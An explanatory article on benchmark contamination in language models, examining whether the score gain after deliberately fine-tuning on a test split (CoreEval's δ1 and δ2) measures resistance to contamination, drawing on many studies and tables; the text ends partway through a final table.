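# Performance gain after fine-tuning on a test set as a measure of resistance to benchmark contamination

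## What is benchmark contamination, and why would researchers train a model on the test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers and researchers use to compare language models. It is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. A model that has trained on the questions may score higher than it would on comparable new ones. To study contamination, some researchers deliberately train a model on the test questions and measure how much its score rises. They treat a small rise as a sign that the benchmark resists contamination.

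### Splits, scores and fine-tuning

For example, one small benchmark consists of Twitter posts, each labelled with one of four emotions (joy, optimism, sadness or anger). *CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for updating old benchmarks, lists 3,257 posts in the dataset's training split and 1,421 in its test split. The dataset's makers provide the training split for teaching a model the task and keep the test split for scoring.

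Suppose a researcher gives a general-purpose model each of the 1,421 test posts and asks it to choose one of the four labels, with no solved examples in the prompt. If the model labels 995 posts correctly, its zero-shot score is 70%. The researcher might then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here the 3,257 labelled posts of the training split. Each training step adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct label more probable. If the score on the test split then rises to 80%, the model has probably become better at labelling emotions, because it was not fine-tuned on any of the test posts.

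People have already labeled those 1,421 posts, so the score is useful as an estimate of how often the model would be right about similar posts that have no label yet. The estimate becomes unreliable if the researcher fine-tunes the model on the test split. The model could then memorize the 1,421 posts and their labels, score close to 100%, and label new posts no better than before. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, call it a core principle of machine learning that a model should not train on the test set used to evaluate it.

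Developers of language models can break this rule unintentionally, because they train on text from a large share of the internet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between familiar and new data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes to contamination. Web scrapers collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Fine-tuning datasets include questions modelled on it. Some practitioners add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Blocking the original files is not enough, because people quickly copy a new benchmark into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination as one reason for dropping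 a leading test of programming ability.

### Two definitions

Contamination can be defined as the presence of test items in training data. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead proposes defining it by its effect, so a model counts as contaminated if its benchmark score is artificially high and does not carry over to real performance on the task, whatever the cause.

To make this precise they compare the benchmark with a reference benchmark for the same task. Raw scores on the two are not comparable, since one may simply be harder, so they use a group of other models to convert between them. Write S(M) for model M's score on the original benchmark and S_ref(M) for its score on the reference. A function H finds M's percentile among the other models on the reference benchmark and returns the score that stands at the same percentile on the original. The excess is then

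S(M) − H(S_ref(M)),

and the model counts as contaminated if the excess is larger than a chosen threshold. In their illustration two models both score 72% on the original benchmark. One of them scores 60% on the reference, which for the other models corresponds to about 37% on the original, so some 35 points of its score have no counterpart in general ability. The other model's excess is about 4 points, with a margin of error of 5.

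Whether a model is judged contaminated depends on the reference. If the reference is the same questions reworded, an excess means that the model's success depends on the exact wording, which Dekoninck and colleagues consider the worst case. New questions of the same kind are a stricter test, and a different benchmark for the same task is the strictest. But comparison with a different benchmark can mislead. The small model Phi-2 showed an excess of 36 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when Dekoninck and colleagues used another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, as the reference. They suspected that the excess came from a difference in format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while MathQA required a single-token answer.

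Test items can be in the training data without inflating the score. Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch, inserted benchmark questions a known number of times, and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on questions they had held out. They measured training in multiples of the "Chinchilla" rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of text (words or pieces of words) per model parameter. For a model of 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the training text was twice the recommended amount. At 15 times the recommended amount, the difference was within the margin of error. In another run, they inserted the questions during one early stretch of training, some of them 144 times. After enough further training on new text, the model was no more accurate on them than on the held-out questions. Models that lose the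 advantage in this way are still contaminated in the sense that they were trained on test items, but not by ConStat's definition.

A score can also be too high when no test data has leaked into training. Suppose a team builds 1,000 variants of a model, each of which would label 70% of all emotion posts correctly, and publishes whichever does best on the 1,421 test posts. If the variants' errors are independent, luck alone will put the winner at about 74%, but it would score about 70% on a fresh set of posts. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest this kind of selection as a possible explanation for the excess scores they found in three models at the top of a public leaderboard with thousands of entries.

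Some cases may count as contamination under one definition but not another. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on half the questions of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, but stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. The second half was clean by provenance because the model had not trained on it, but its score looks inflated compared with the result on the detective puzzles. This comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was barely above chance on the puzzles before fine-tuning. The score might not look inflated compared with accuracy on new MuSR questions.

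It is clearer to use "contamination" only for the presence of test items in training data and "inflated score" for the effect, since one can occur without the other.

### Why provenance is hard to establish

Anyone with the training data can search it for test items. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, whose developers publish their data, and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in one of the fine-tuning datasets. The developers have since corrected the error. Most developers do not allow such a search. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only 9 had released the training data or published statistics on its overlap with test sets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025)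 scored 13 companies on their openness and concluded that none adequately disclosed this overlap.

New laws have done little to change this. California requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar rule (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026). Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, found the first disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Such a list is too general to show whether 1,421 particular Twitter posts were in the training data.

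The alternative is to infer whether a text was in the training data from the model's behaviour, such as the probability it assigns to the text. This works poorly so far. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such methods on models with public training data, using texts from inside and outside that data that were otherwise similar. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Pooling the evidence over a whole dataset has not made detection reliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) applied three detection methods across 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 checks. None of the three could reliably identify which split of a benchmark a model had trained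 on, which matters here because developers may legitimately use a training split.

Even word-for-word recitation does not prove that a model was trained on the exact text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed texts from a model's training data and tested whether it could still complete them. When they removed only exact matches, the model still completed about 40% of the texts verbatim. When they also removed near matches, this fell to about 1%. Much of the recitation evidently came from close copies, which a search for the exact text would have missed.

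Even complete training records would show only whether a model saw a test item, not how much this changed its score. Singh (2026) argues in *LeakScale* that these are separate questions. Measuring the change requires a comparison with the same model trained without the item, and no such version exists for a finished commercial model. Comparing leaked items with clean ones is a poor substitute, since the leaked items may be easier or more widely discussed.

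Deliberate contamination supplies what is missing. The researcher takes a model whose weights are open to further training, records its score, trains it on the test items and scores it again. The researcher now knows which items went in and how many times, and has a score from before to compare with the score after. (What the model trained on before the experiment remains as obscure as ever.)

### An early demonstration

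In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential experiment of this type. They trained four models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters further on leaked benchmark material, choosing models whose makers had described the training data or checked it for contamination. The mildest leak contained only the training set for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Larger leaks added the training sets of all the other benchmarks in the study, then the prompts used in testing, and finally the test sets. They scored every version on 16 benchmarks, alongside LLaMA models of 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters that had no extra training.

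The table gives the results for the most extreme setting. The untouched LLaMA-65B scored 64.50 on MMLU.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU before | MMLU after the full leak | Benchmarks (of 16) on which it beat LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 24.04 | 52.25 | 8 |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 42.87 | 75.05 | 10 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 billion | 26.49 | 87.31 | 15 |
| LLaMA-2 | 7 billion | 42.95 | 96.34 | 15 |

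Zhou and colleagues said the leak led 1.3-billion-parameter models to outperform 65-billion-parameter ones on most tasks. That is true of phi-1.5, but GPT-Neo did so on exactly half. In both cases, a model with a fiftieth of the parameters overtook a much stronger one without a matching gain in ability. Part of the rise came from the leaked training sets and prompts, before any test items were added. Training on the test questions does not guarantee a higher score, however. The two larger models improved on all 16 benchmarks, but the smallest ones did not, and phi-1.5 fell from 28.51 to 22.82 on GSM8K.

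The training also lowered performance on other tasks. After LLaMA-2 was trained on the leaked training sets alone, its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, dropped from 26.83 to 8.54, and its score for summarising documents fell almost to zero.

These numbers probably overstate what an accidental leak would do. Zhou and colleagues trained their models on the leaked data last and by itself, because they lacked the resources to train models from scratch with the leak mixed in. They acknowledged that a leak during the original training might have different effects. Bordt and colleagues later measured how models forget leaked items, which is one reason to expect a smaller effect when a great deal of other text follows the leak.

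Zhou and colleagues meant their experiment as a warning. They included the setting with leaked test sets for reference only and said that it should never occur in practice. They advised developers to check their training data for overlap with benchmarks and report what they find, and benchmark maintainers to test with varied prompts. They took a large rise in score as evidence that leaks make benchmark results untrustworthy. They did not propose the size of the rise as a measure of how well a benchmark or a model resists contamination, but Zhao and colleagues, who cite the experiment as a precedent for their own simulated leaks, do use it that way.

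## How is the gain computed, and why is a small one read as resistance?

Zhao and colleagues measure the effect of deliberate contamination by the test-only gain:

δ1 = P_test − P_zero

Here P_zero is the zero-shot score on the test split, and P_test is the score on the same items after fine-tuning only on those items and their correct answers. Zhao and colleagues treat "a smaller boost" as "indicating greater resistance to contamination". They took the approach from earlier work on rewriting benchmarks. In *Automating Dataset Updates Towards Reliable and Timely Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models on leaked test items and marked rises of less than 5 points in blue and larger ones in red.

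### The set-up in CoreEval

Zhao and colleagues measured the gain for eight open models on five classification tasks. The last column of the table is the average of the gains they report for the eight models.

| Task | What the model decides | Test items | Average δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Which of four emotions a Twitter post expresses | 1,421 | 12.0 |
| Irony | Whether a post is ironic | 784 | 36.8 |
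| Stance | Whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target | 1,249 | 29.0 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same thing | 1,587 | 19.6 |
| RTE | Whether one passage implies another | 277 | 15.1 |

A model's answers can depend on how the question is worded, so they averaged the scores from three prompt templates for each task. For example, only two of the three irony templates asked for the answer in JSON, a structured text format. They then fine-tuned the model for three passes over test prompts combined with the test items and correct labels.

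The score is macro F1 rather than accuracy. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose 10 posts out of 100 are ironic and a model answers "not irony" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is about 95 for "not irony" and 0 for "irony", which gives a macro F1 of about 47.

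### The gains on the original datasets

The average gain over the five tasks ranged from 12.01 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 31.16 for Llama2-13B. Each final score in the table is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Model | Zero-shot score | δ1 | Score after fine-tuning on the test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.90 | 12.01 | 84.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.45 | 17.45 | 92.90 |
| Llama3-8B | 69.74 | 18.95 | 88.69 |
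| Yi1.5-6B | 66.04 | 23.51 | 89.55 |
| Ministral-8B | 67.60 | 25.17 | 92.77 |
| Yi1.5-9B | 70.12 | 25.22 | 95.34 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 67.72 | 26.50 | 94.22 |
| Llama2-13B | 57.62 | 31.16 | 88.78 |

The largest single gain was Llama2-13B's on irony, where its score rose 52.46 points, from 43.29 zero-shot to 95.75. Random guessing on a two-label task such as irony gives a macro F1 of about 50, so the model did slightly worse than guessing before fine-tuning. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-7B rose only 6.65 points on emotion, from 74.43 to 81.08.

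On the usual interpretation, Llama2-13B is the least resistant of the eight models because it gained the most. But its gain was large mainly because it started with by far the lowest score. Even after fine-tuning, it scored below five of the other seven models.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how much of the test split they leaked. The average gain was 13.30 points when they leaked a fifth of the items, 20.62 with three fifths and 24.95 with all of them. The last figure should equal the average of the eight gains in the table, but that average is 22.50. Because the two averages differ by about 2.5 points, small differences between models deserve little weight.

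### Which models can be measured

Computing δ1 requires either the model's weights or a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. Zhao and colleagues gave the same zero-shot tests to three proprietary models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which averaged between 72 and 75 points, but they do not report δ1 for any of the three. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Running LoRA oneself requires a copy of the weights, which these companies do not release. A fine-tuning service would remove the need for a copy, but the company would control part of the training recipe, and the results might not be comparable with those for open models.

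The researcher also needs the answers to the test. If a benchmark's owners keep the answers private, only they can compute the gain.

### Leaking the questions without the answers

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the text of the test items without the labels, and the gains almost disappeared. The averages for the eight models ranged from −2.76 to 0.08, and the negative ones came mostly from RTE, where some scores fell sharply. On the other four tasks, every gain was between −0.48 and 1.52 points. Of these 32 gains, 18 are positive and 13 are negative, which looks like noise around zero, although Zhao and colleagues describe the values as predominantly negative.

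This makes sense for classification, because training on the text of a Twitter post does not teach a model whether the annotators called it ironic. However, the text-only runs on those four tasks used a learning rate ten times lower than the labelled runs, so the two are not entirely comparable.

Research on code supports the result without using fine-tuning. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied LLaMA and StarCoder, two large models with public training data. For each task, they collected 100 examples that appeared at least partly in that data and compared the models' scores on them with scores on copies with renamed functions and variables. Scores did not differ significantly when the training data contained only the input, only the output, or both in separate places. When input and output appeared together, scores for generating code were 6%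 to 22% higher on the originals.

An earlier experiment gave mixed results on whether test items raise scores more when their answers are included. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and added test items to the training text, with or without the answers. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the text alone raised the score from 9.07 to 9.78, and text with answers raised it to 11.45. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, models scored 54.89% with the text alone and 51.02% with answers. But the uncontaminated models scored 48.34%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and their scores varied by a few points from run to run, so the SST-2 result is weak evidence that unlabelled text helps.

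The text-only result may not extend to SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in the accompanying passage. A leak of the text therefore includes the answer, though it isn't marked. Zhao and colleagues tested only classification, where the label is normally absent from the text.

For classification, then, δ1 measures the effect of the more harmful kind of leak, in which the training data contains both questions and answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) also considers leaks with labels generally more serious, because a model can memorise the pairs directly. Scraping the 1,421 emotion posts from Twitter, without the annotators' labels, would have contaminated the training data but would probably have had little effect on the score.

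### The argument from a small gain to resistance

Zhao and colleagues do not spell out why a small gain should indicate resistance. The inference seems to need three premises:

1. Deliberate fine-tuning on the test imitates what happens when test items get into training data by accident.
2. The rise in score is spurious, meaning that the model has not become better at the task.
3. A smaller rise means that a real leak would inflate the score less.

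### Does fine-tuning imitate an accidental leak?

Some real leaks happen during fine-tuning. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collected reports of contamination from researchers, including 317 that involved test splits. Among open models, the largest group of reports (14) concerned models fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. The copies of ZebraLogic that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data were also in a fine-tuning dataset. The experiment reproduces leaks like these fairly closely.

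Fine-tuning also leaves traces a contamination detector can find. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a detector that measures how a model's confidence changes as more samples from a dataset appear in the prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a dataset, the detector's contamination score for that dataset consistently rose above 90%. This result does not show that fine-tuning inflates benchmark scores as much as an accidental leak would.

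The premise would fail if the same items had very different effects depending on when the model saw them, and there is good evidence of this for leaks during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Bordt and colleagues trained a partly trained version of OLMo-7B on benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. They then resumed ordinary pre-training for 13% of the time that remained in the original run, and 87% of the increase disappeared, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated their earlier experiment on small models and also found substantial forgetting. CoreEval tested its models immediately after fine-tuning, before any further training could cause forgetting.

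Scores also depend on how many copies of the test a model trains on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics, into the training text. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. An experiment with a single, concentrated dose could easily miss such a threshold.

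The gain from fine-tuning is not necessarily an upper limit on the effect of contamination, even though fine-tuning comes last. Bordt and colleagues found that their models overfitted most to questions repeated throughout training, and less to questions that came near the end. Fine-tuning is a reasonable stand-in for contamination when labelled items leak late in training, but a doubtful one when items are scattered through pre-training, where the real effect could be smaller or larger than the measured gain.

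### Is the rise spurious?

When small models overtook LLaMA-65B after training on leaked tests, Zhou and colleagues called the result "benchmark cheating" and denied that it implied any improvement in capacity. The clearest support for this view comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested their contaminated models on two altered versions of MATH, one with only the wording changed and the other with only the numbers changed. Scores on both fell to nearly zero, no matter how many copies of the test the models had been trained on. The models had memorised particular texts and could not solve even slightly different problems.

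But those models were far too small to do competition mathematics, so they had no existing ability for the training to improve. The CoreEval models were much larger, and most could already do the tasks moderately well. Fine-tuning could have taught them how the annotators used the labels, or simply how to answer in the required format.

Someone who accepts this could still call the whole rise misleading, because a leaderboard compares models that have not all practised the same task, and a model that has practised gets an advantage even if it really has improved. Zhou and colleagues take this view of leaked training splits. They trained GPT-Neo, an English-language model, on the training splits of all their benchmarks, and its score on a Chinese reading test rose from 24.18 to 48.62 without training on any test items. They regarded this improvement as spurious too. Their complaint about the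 ranking is fair, but it is a weaker claim than that the model has only memorised answers.

The stronger claim would fail if scores also rose on comparable items that the model had not trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues measured accuracy on both kinds of item after fine-tuning on data that included exact copies of test items. In the heavier of two settings, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 99.2% on seen items and from 51.2% to 65.6% on unseen ones, a gain about a third as large. Olmo-3-7B's accuracy rose by about 26 points on seen items but by only 1.4 on unseen ones. The spurious share of a gain seems to depend on the model, and a single before-and-after score is not enough to determine it.

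Zhao and colleagues took the measure from Ying and colleagues, who give a similar warning. Ying and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on a leaked set of questions about algorithms, with explanations of the answers, and then tested it on newly generated questions of the same type. Its score rose from 3.4% to 43.3%. They suspected that the model had learned which answers were likely, because the correct answers were all numbers from 1 to 10.

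CoreEval's own gains on irony may also include a good deal of this kind of learning. The average gain was 31.09 points when a fifth of the test posts were leaked and 41.98 when all of them were. If Zhao and colleagues scored the models on the whole test split, memorisation cannot explain the 31.09-point gain, because the models started at about 59 points and perfect recall of a fifth of the posts would have corrected only about 8% of the answers. If they scored only the leaked fifth, memorisation alone could explain it.

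Zhao and colleagues accept that δ1 mixes memorisation with a better understanding of the task, so they also report δ2, for which they add the test split to the training split when fine-tuning.

### Would a real leak inflate the score less?

The argument for the third premise is that every model gets the same treatment. If two models train on the same items for the same number of passes and one rises by 12 points and the other by 31, the second seems more sensitive to leaked items. Real leaks may be milder than this training, but the ranking would still hold if the models kept the same order at every level of exposure. Bordt and colleagues found some of the regularity this requires. When other factors were fixed, the effect of contamination grew steadily with the number of repetitions and with model size.

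In the same study, the ranking of the models changes as the dose increases, so the premise fails. Bordt and colleagues compared accuracy on leaked and held-out questions for four model sizes, each trained on the recommended amount of text. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on held-out questions | Advantage on questions seen 4 times | Advantage on questions seen 144 times |
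|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22% | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.72% | 11.0 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.16% | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06% | 15.6 | 43.3 |

The smallest model gained the least from the leak after 4 repetitions but the most after 144. By then all four models answered 95% to 96% of the leaked questions correctly, so each model's gain depended almost entirely on how low its score had started. Someone who tested only 144 repetitions would have concluded that the largest model was the most resistant, even though 4 repetitions inflated its score nearly three times as much as the smallest model's.

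CoreEval fine-tuned its models for only three passes over the test data, but fine-tuning is a concentrated form of exposure, and four of the eight models ended with average scores above 92 points. Their gains probably depend considerably on their starting scores. Models that ended lower, such as Qwen2.5-7B at 84.91, still had room to improve, so a small gain is better evidence that they learned less from the leaked data.

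More exposure may not produce a larger effect, even within a single model. Jiang and colleagues found that scores on three of their four datasets rose as the number of leaked copies increased to about 10 and then fell, in some cases below the uncontaminated level by 20 copies. Their models were small and mostly scored near chance, so this pattern is less certain than the steady growth Bordt and colleagues observed.

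To test the premise directly, researchers could take several partly trained models, measure each one's test-only gain on a copy, and then leak the same items into the continued pre-training of the originals. If the models with the smallest gains also had the least inflated scores, that would be evidence that the gain predicts how much real contamination inflates a model's score. None of these experiments included that comparison.

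## What does adding the training data change?

To separate memorisation from task learning, Zhao and colleagues also compute the added-test gain:

δ2 = P_train+test − P_train

P_train is a model's score on the test split after fine-tuning on the training split alone, and P_train+test is its score on the test split after fine-tuning on both splits. For the emotion benchmark, this compares a model fine-tuned on the 3,257 training posts with one fine-tuned on those posts plus the 1,421 test posts.

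Zhao and colleagues call δ2 "a more reliable indicator of contamination" than δ1 because a model can learn the task from the training split. After training on thousands of labelled posts, it should have learned the answer format, how common each label is and what the annotators counted as optimism. It then has little left to learn from the test posts except their labels.

### Splitting the gain in an earlier experiment

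Zhou and colleagues trained a separate version of each model for each size of leak, so their results allow a similar calculation. The table shows LLaMA-2's results on four of their benchmarks. HellaSwag tests common sense, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Benchmark | Untrained | With all training sets | With test prompts too | With test sets too | Added by the test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
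| MMLU | 42.95 | 52.15 | 56.04 | 96.34 | 40.30 |
| HellaSwag | 55.34 | 61.08 | 61.19 | 99.47 | 38.28 |
| BoolQ | 71.68 | 88.72 | 87.86 | 99.08 | 11.22 |
| GSM8K | 12.96 | 23.88 | 30.17 | 37.60 | 7.43 |

On MMLU, the training sets added 9.20 points, the test prompts 3.89 and the test sets 40.30. About three quarters of the total rise came only when the model trained on the test questions themselves, which suggests that most of it was memorisation.

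The MMLU result is harder to interpret, though, because its official training set comes from other question-answering benchmarks rather than the same exam. That set can teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions but covers little of the exam's law or history, so a better-matched training set might have supplied some of the 40.30 points. HellaSwag has its own training set, and the test sets still added 38.28 points there.

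On GSM8K, the test sets added only 7.43 of the 24.64 points gained. The model still got most of the leaked problems wrong, so it cannot have memorised many of them in a usable form. One likely reason is that GSM8K requires a written solution, while MMLU requires only a choice among four options. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a model that generates its answer may have to produce tens to thousands of tokens without straying from the solution it memorised. In their experiments, scores on MATH fell as solutions got longer, except in heavily contaminated models that sampled with little randomness.

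### How the two gains compare in CoreEval

The added-test gain is much smaller than the test-only gain for every model Zhao and colleagues tested. On the original datasets, the test-only gain (δ1) averages 22.5 points over the eight models, and the added-test gain (δ2) averages 7.6. In the table, rank 1 is the model with the smallest gain, usually interpreted as the most resistant to contamination.

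| Model | δ1 | Rank by δ1 | δ2 | Rank by δ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.01 | 1 | 4.74 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.45 | 2 | 7.19 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 18.95 | 3 | 6.84 | 2 |
| Yi1.5-6B | 23.51 | 4 | 7.69 | 5 |
| Ministral-8B | 25.17 | 5 | 7.70 | 6 |
| Yi1.5-9B | 25.22 | 6 | 10.65 | 8 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 26.50 | 7 | 8.86 | 7 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.16 | 8 | 7.07 | 3 |

Llama2-13B moves from last place to third. Seven of the 28 possible pairs of models change order between the two rankings, and five of those involve Llama2-13B. The other seven models keep nearly the same order.

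Third place may not mean much, because differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. Five of the models have δ2 values between 6.84 and 7.70. The eight values here average 7.59, but Zhao and colleagues give the overall average as 7.87 in a second table. The comparison does show that Llama2-13B, which looked far more sensitive to contamination than any other model, is unremarkable once every model has trained on the task.

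Adding the training data reduces the gain most on irony, where Llama2-13B's gain falls from 52.46 points to 7.97. Across all eight models, the average gain falls from 36.8 to 8.8 on irony, but only from 12.0 to 5.8 on emotion. Five of the eight models started within 7 points of chance on irony, so they had a lot to learn from the training split.

### Does the added-test gain isolate memorisation?

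Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement measured by δ2 "solely to test set exposure". The test items are the only thing added, but they are also extra examples of the task, so they can raise the score without any memorisation. They enlarge the fine-tuning data by 11% (RTE) to 48% (stance), and with three passes over the data, the number of training steps grows in proportion. Any extra labelled examples could have produced some of δ2. Spiesberger and colleagues found this kind of effect on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and by 9 on the other.

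CoreEval contains weak evidence that extra data is not the main cause of the gain. δ2 averages 7.5 points on RTE, which receives the smallest addition, but only 5.8 on emotion, where the test split enlarges the data by 44%. If extra data were the main cause, one might expect RTE to gain the least. Extra training steps alone also seem to do little. When Zhao and colleagues added the test items without their labels, δ2 was between −0.52 and 0.83 points on every task except RTE, although they used a lower learning rate for those runs.

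#### Less room to rise

A model that scores well after training on the task has few points left to gain from the test set, so a small gain doesn't always mean that a benchmark resists contamination. Adding the test sets raised LLaMA-2's score by 11.22 points on BoolQ and 7.43 on GSM8K, so both benchmarks look fairly resistant by this measure. But on BoolQ the model already scored 87.86, and it gained 92% of the remaining 12.14 points. On GSM8K it gained 11% of the almost 70 points available, because it failed to learn most of the answers.

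Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, 100 − P_train, would separate these cases. MMLU and BoolQ would then look equally vulnerable, at 92% each. Zhao and colleagues do not report P_train, so the published results don't allow this correction for CoreEval.

If a model fine-tuned on both splits scores about as well as one fine-tuned on the test split alone, P_train would be roughly between 80 and 86 for all eight models, even though their zero-shot scores ranged from 58 to 75. Qwen2.5-7B would have gained about a quarter of its remaining room for improvement, and Yi1.5-9B about 70%. If this assumption is roughly right, lack of room for improvement does not explain why Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest δ2.

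#### Effects that do not add up

Subtracting P_train removes the effect of task learning only if the training split changes the score by the same amount whether or not the model has memorised test items. Schaeffer and colleagues found a case where the amount differs. They fine-tuned their contaminated models on the MATH training set and measured the loss on the test set, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct solutions.

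Fine-tuning lowered the loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test during pre-training, made no difference at 10, and raised it for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were still learning something about the task, since fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions on altered problems that none of the models had seen. But they were also forgetting the solutions they had memorised, which raised their loss by more than the learning lowered it.

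These models were very small, and they saw the test items long before the training set. In CoreEval, the model trains on both splits during the same fine-tuning, so it has less opportunity to forget the test items. But thousands of other examples could still interfere with memorising them, and δ2 would then understate how much the model memorises when only the test set leaks. The model also learns more about the task from the training set, which raises δ2, so it is unclear whether δ2 is too high or too low.

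#### Why δ2 falls as the training data grows

As one test of their interpretation, Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with only part of the training split, while still adding the whole test split.

| Share of training split used | Average δ2 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.10 |
| 40% | 9.57 |
| 60% | 9.25 |
| 80% | 8.42 |
| 100% | 7.87 |

They argue that this decline confirms that δ2 isolates contamination. With little training data, a model has to learn the task partly from the test items, which inflates δ2, and more training data removes that inflation. This is plausible because, with a fifth of the training split, the emotion model trains on about 650 training posts and 1,421 test posts, so most of the examples it learns the task from are test posts.

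More training data should raise P_train, which leaves fewer points for the test items to add, and this alone could produce the same decline in δ2. The test items also become a smaller part of the data, falling from 69% to 30% for emotion, which might make them harder to memorise. Publishing P_train for each share would help distinguish these explanations.

The final fifth of the training split, added in the last row, still lowered δ2 by about half a point, and a larger split might lower it further. If Zhao and colleagues are right about the cause of the decline, the 7.87 points probably still include some task learning.

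### The missing control

To find out how much of δ2 comes from having seen the particular test items, a researcher could add an equal number of fresh items instead. These are comparable labelled items that belong to neither the test split nor the training data already in use. Writing P_train+fresh for the resulting score on the test split, the added-test gain divides into two parts:

δ2 = (P_train+fresh − P_train) + (P_train+test − P_train+fresh)

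The first bracket is the gain from more examples and more training steps. The second is the extra gain from training on the items used for scoring. It is much more likely to reflect memorisation, though it is still limited by the ceiling.

Fresh items can come from the existing training split. A researcher could choose 1,421 of the 3,257 emotion training posts as the fresh items, then fine-tune one copy of the model on all 3,257 training posts and another on the other 1,836 plus the 1,421 test posts. Both copies would train on the same number of posts. The training split is large enough for this in all five CoreEval datasets.

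Zhao and colleagues may already have trained most of the models they would need for the control. Three fifths of the emotion training split plus the test split comes to about 3,375 posts, close to the 3,257 in the full training split. Comparing the scores of models trained on these two sets would approximate the control, but they published only the change in each model's score from adding the test split.

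Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, ran this control on GPT-2 Large, a small, early language model. They divided each dataset into three equal parts, one for training, one for testing and one of fresh items. They fine-tuned one version of the model only on the training part. A second version first trained on the fresh items and a third on the test items, each mixed with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and both then had the same fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one on SQuAD and on the Children's Book Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages from children's books.

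| Benchmark | Training split only | With fresh items | With test items | Total gain from test items | Part not matched by fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 41.76 | 52.44 | 53.38 | 11.62 | 0.94 |
| Children's Book Test | 19.41 | 44.19 | 52.06 | 32.65 | 7.87 |

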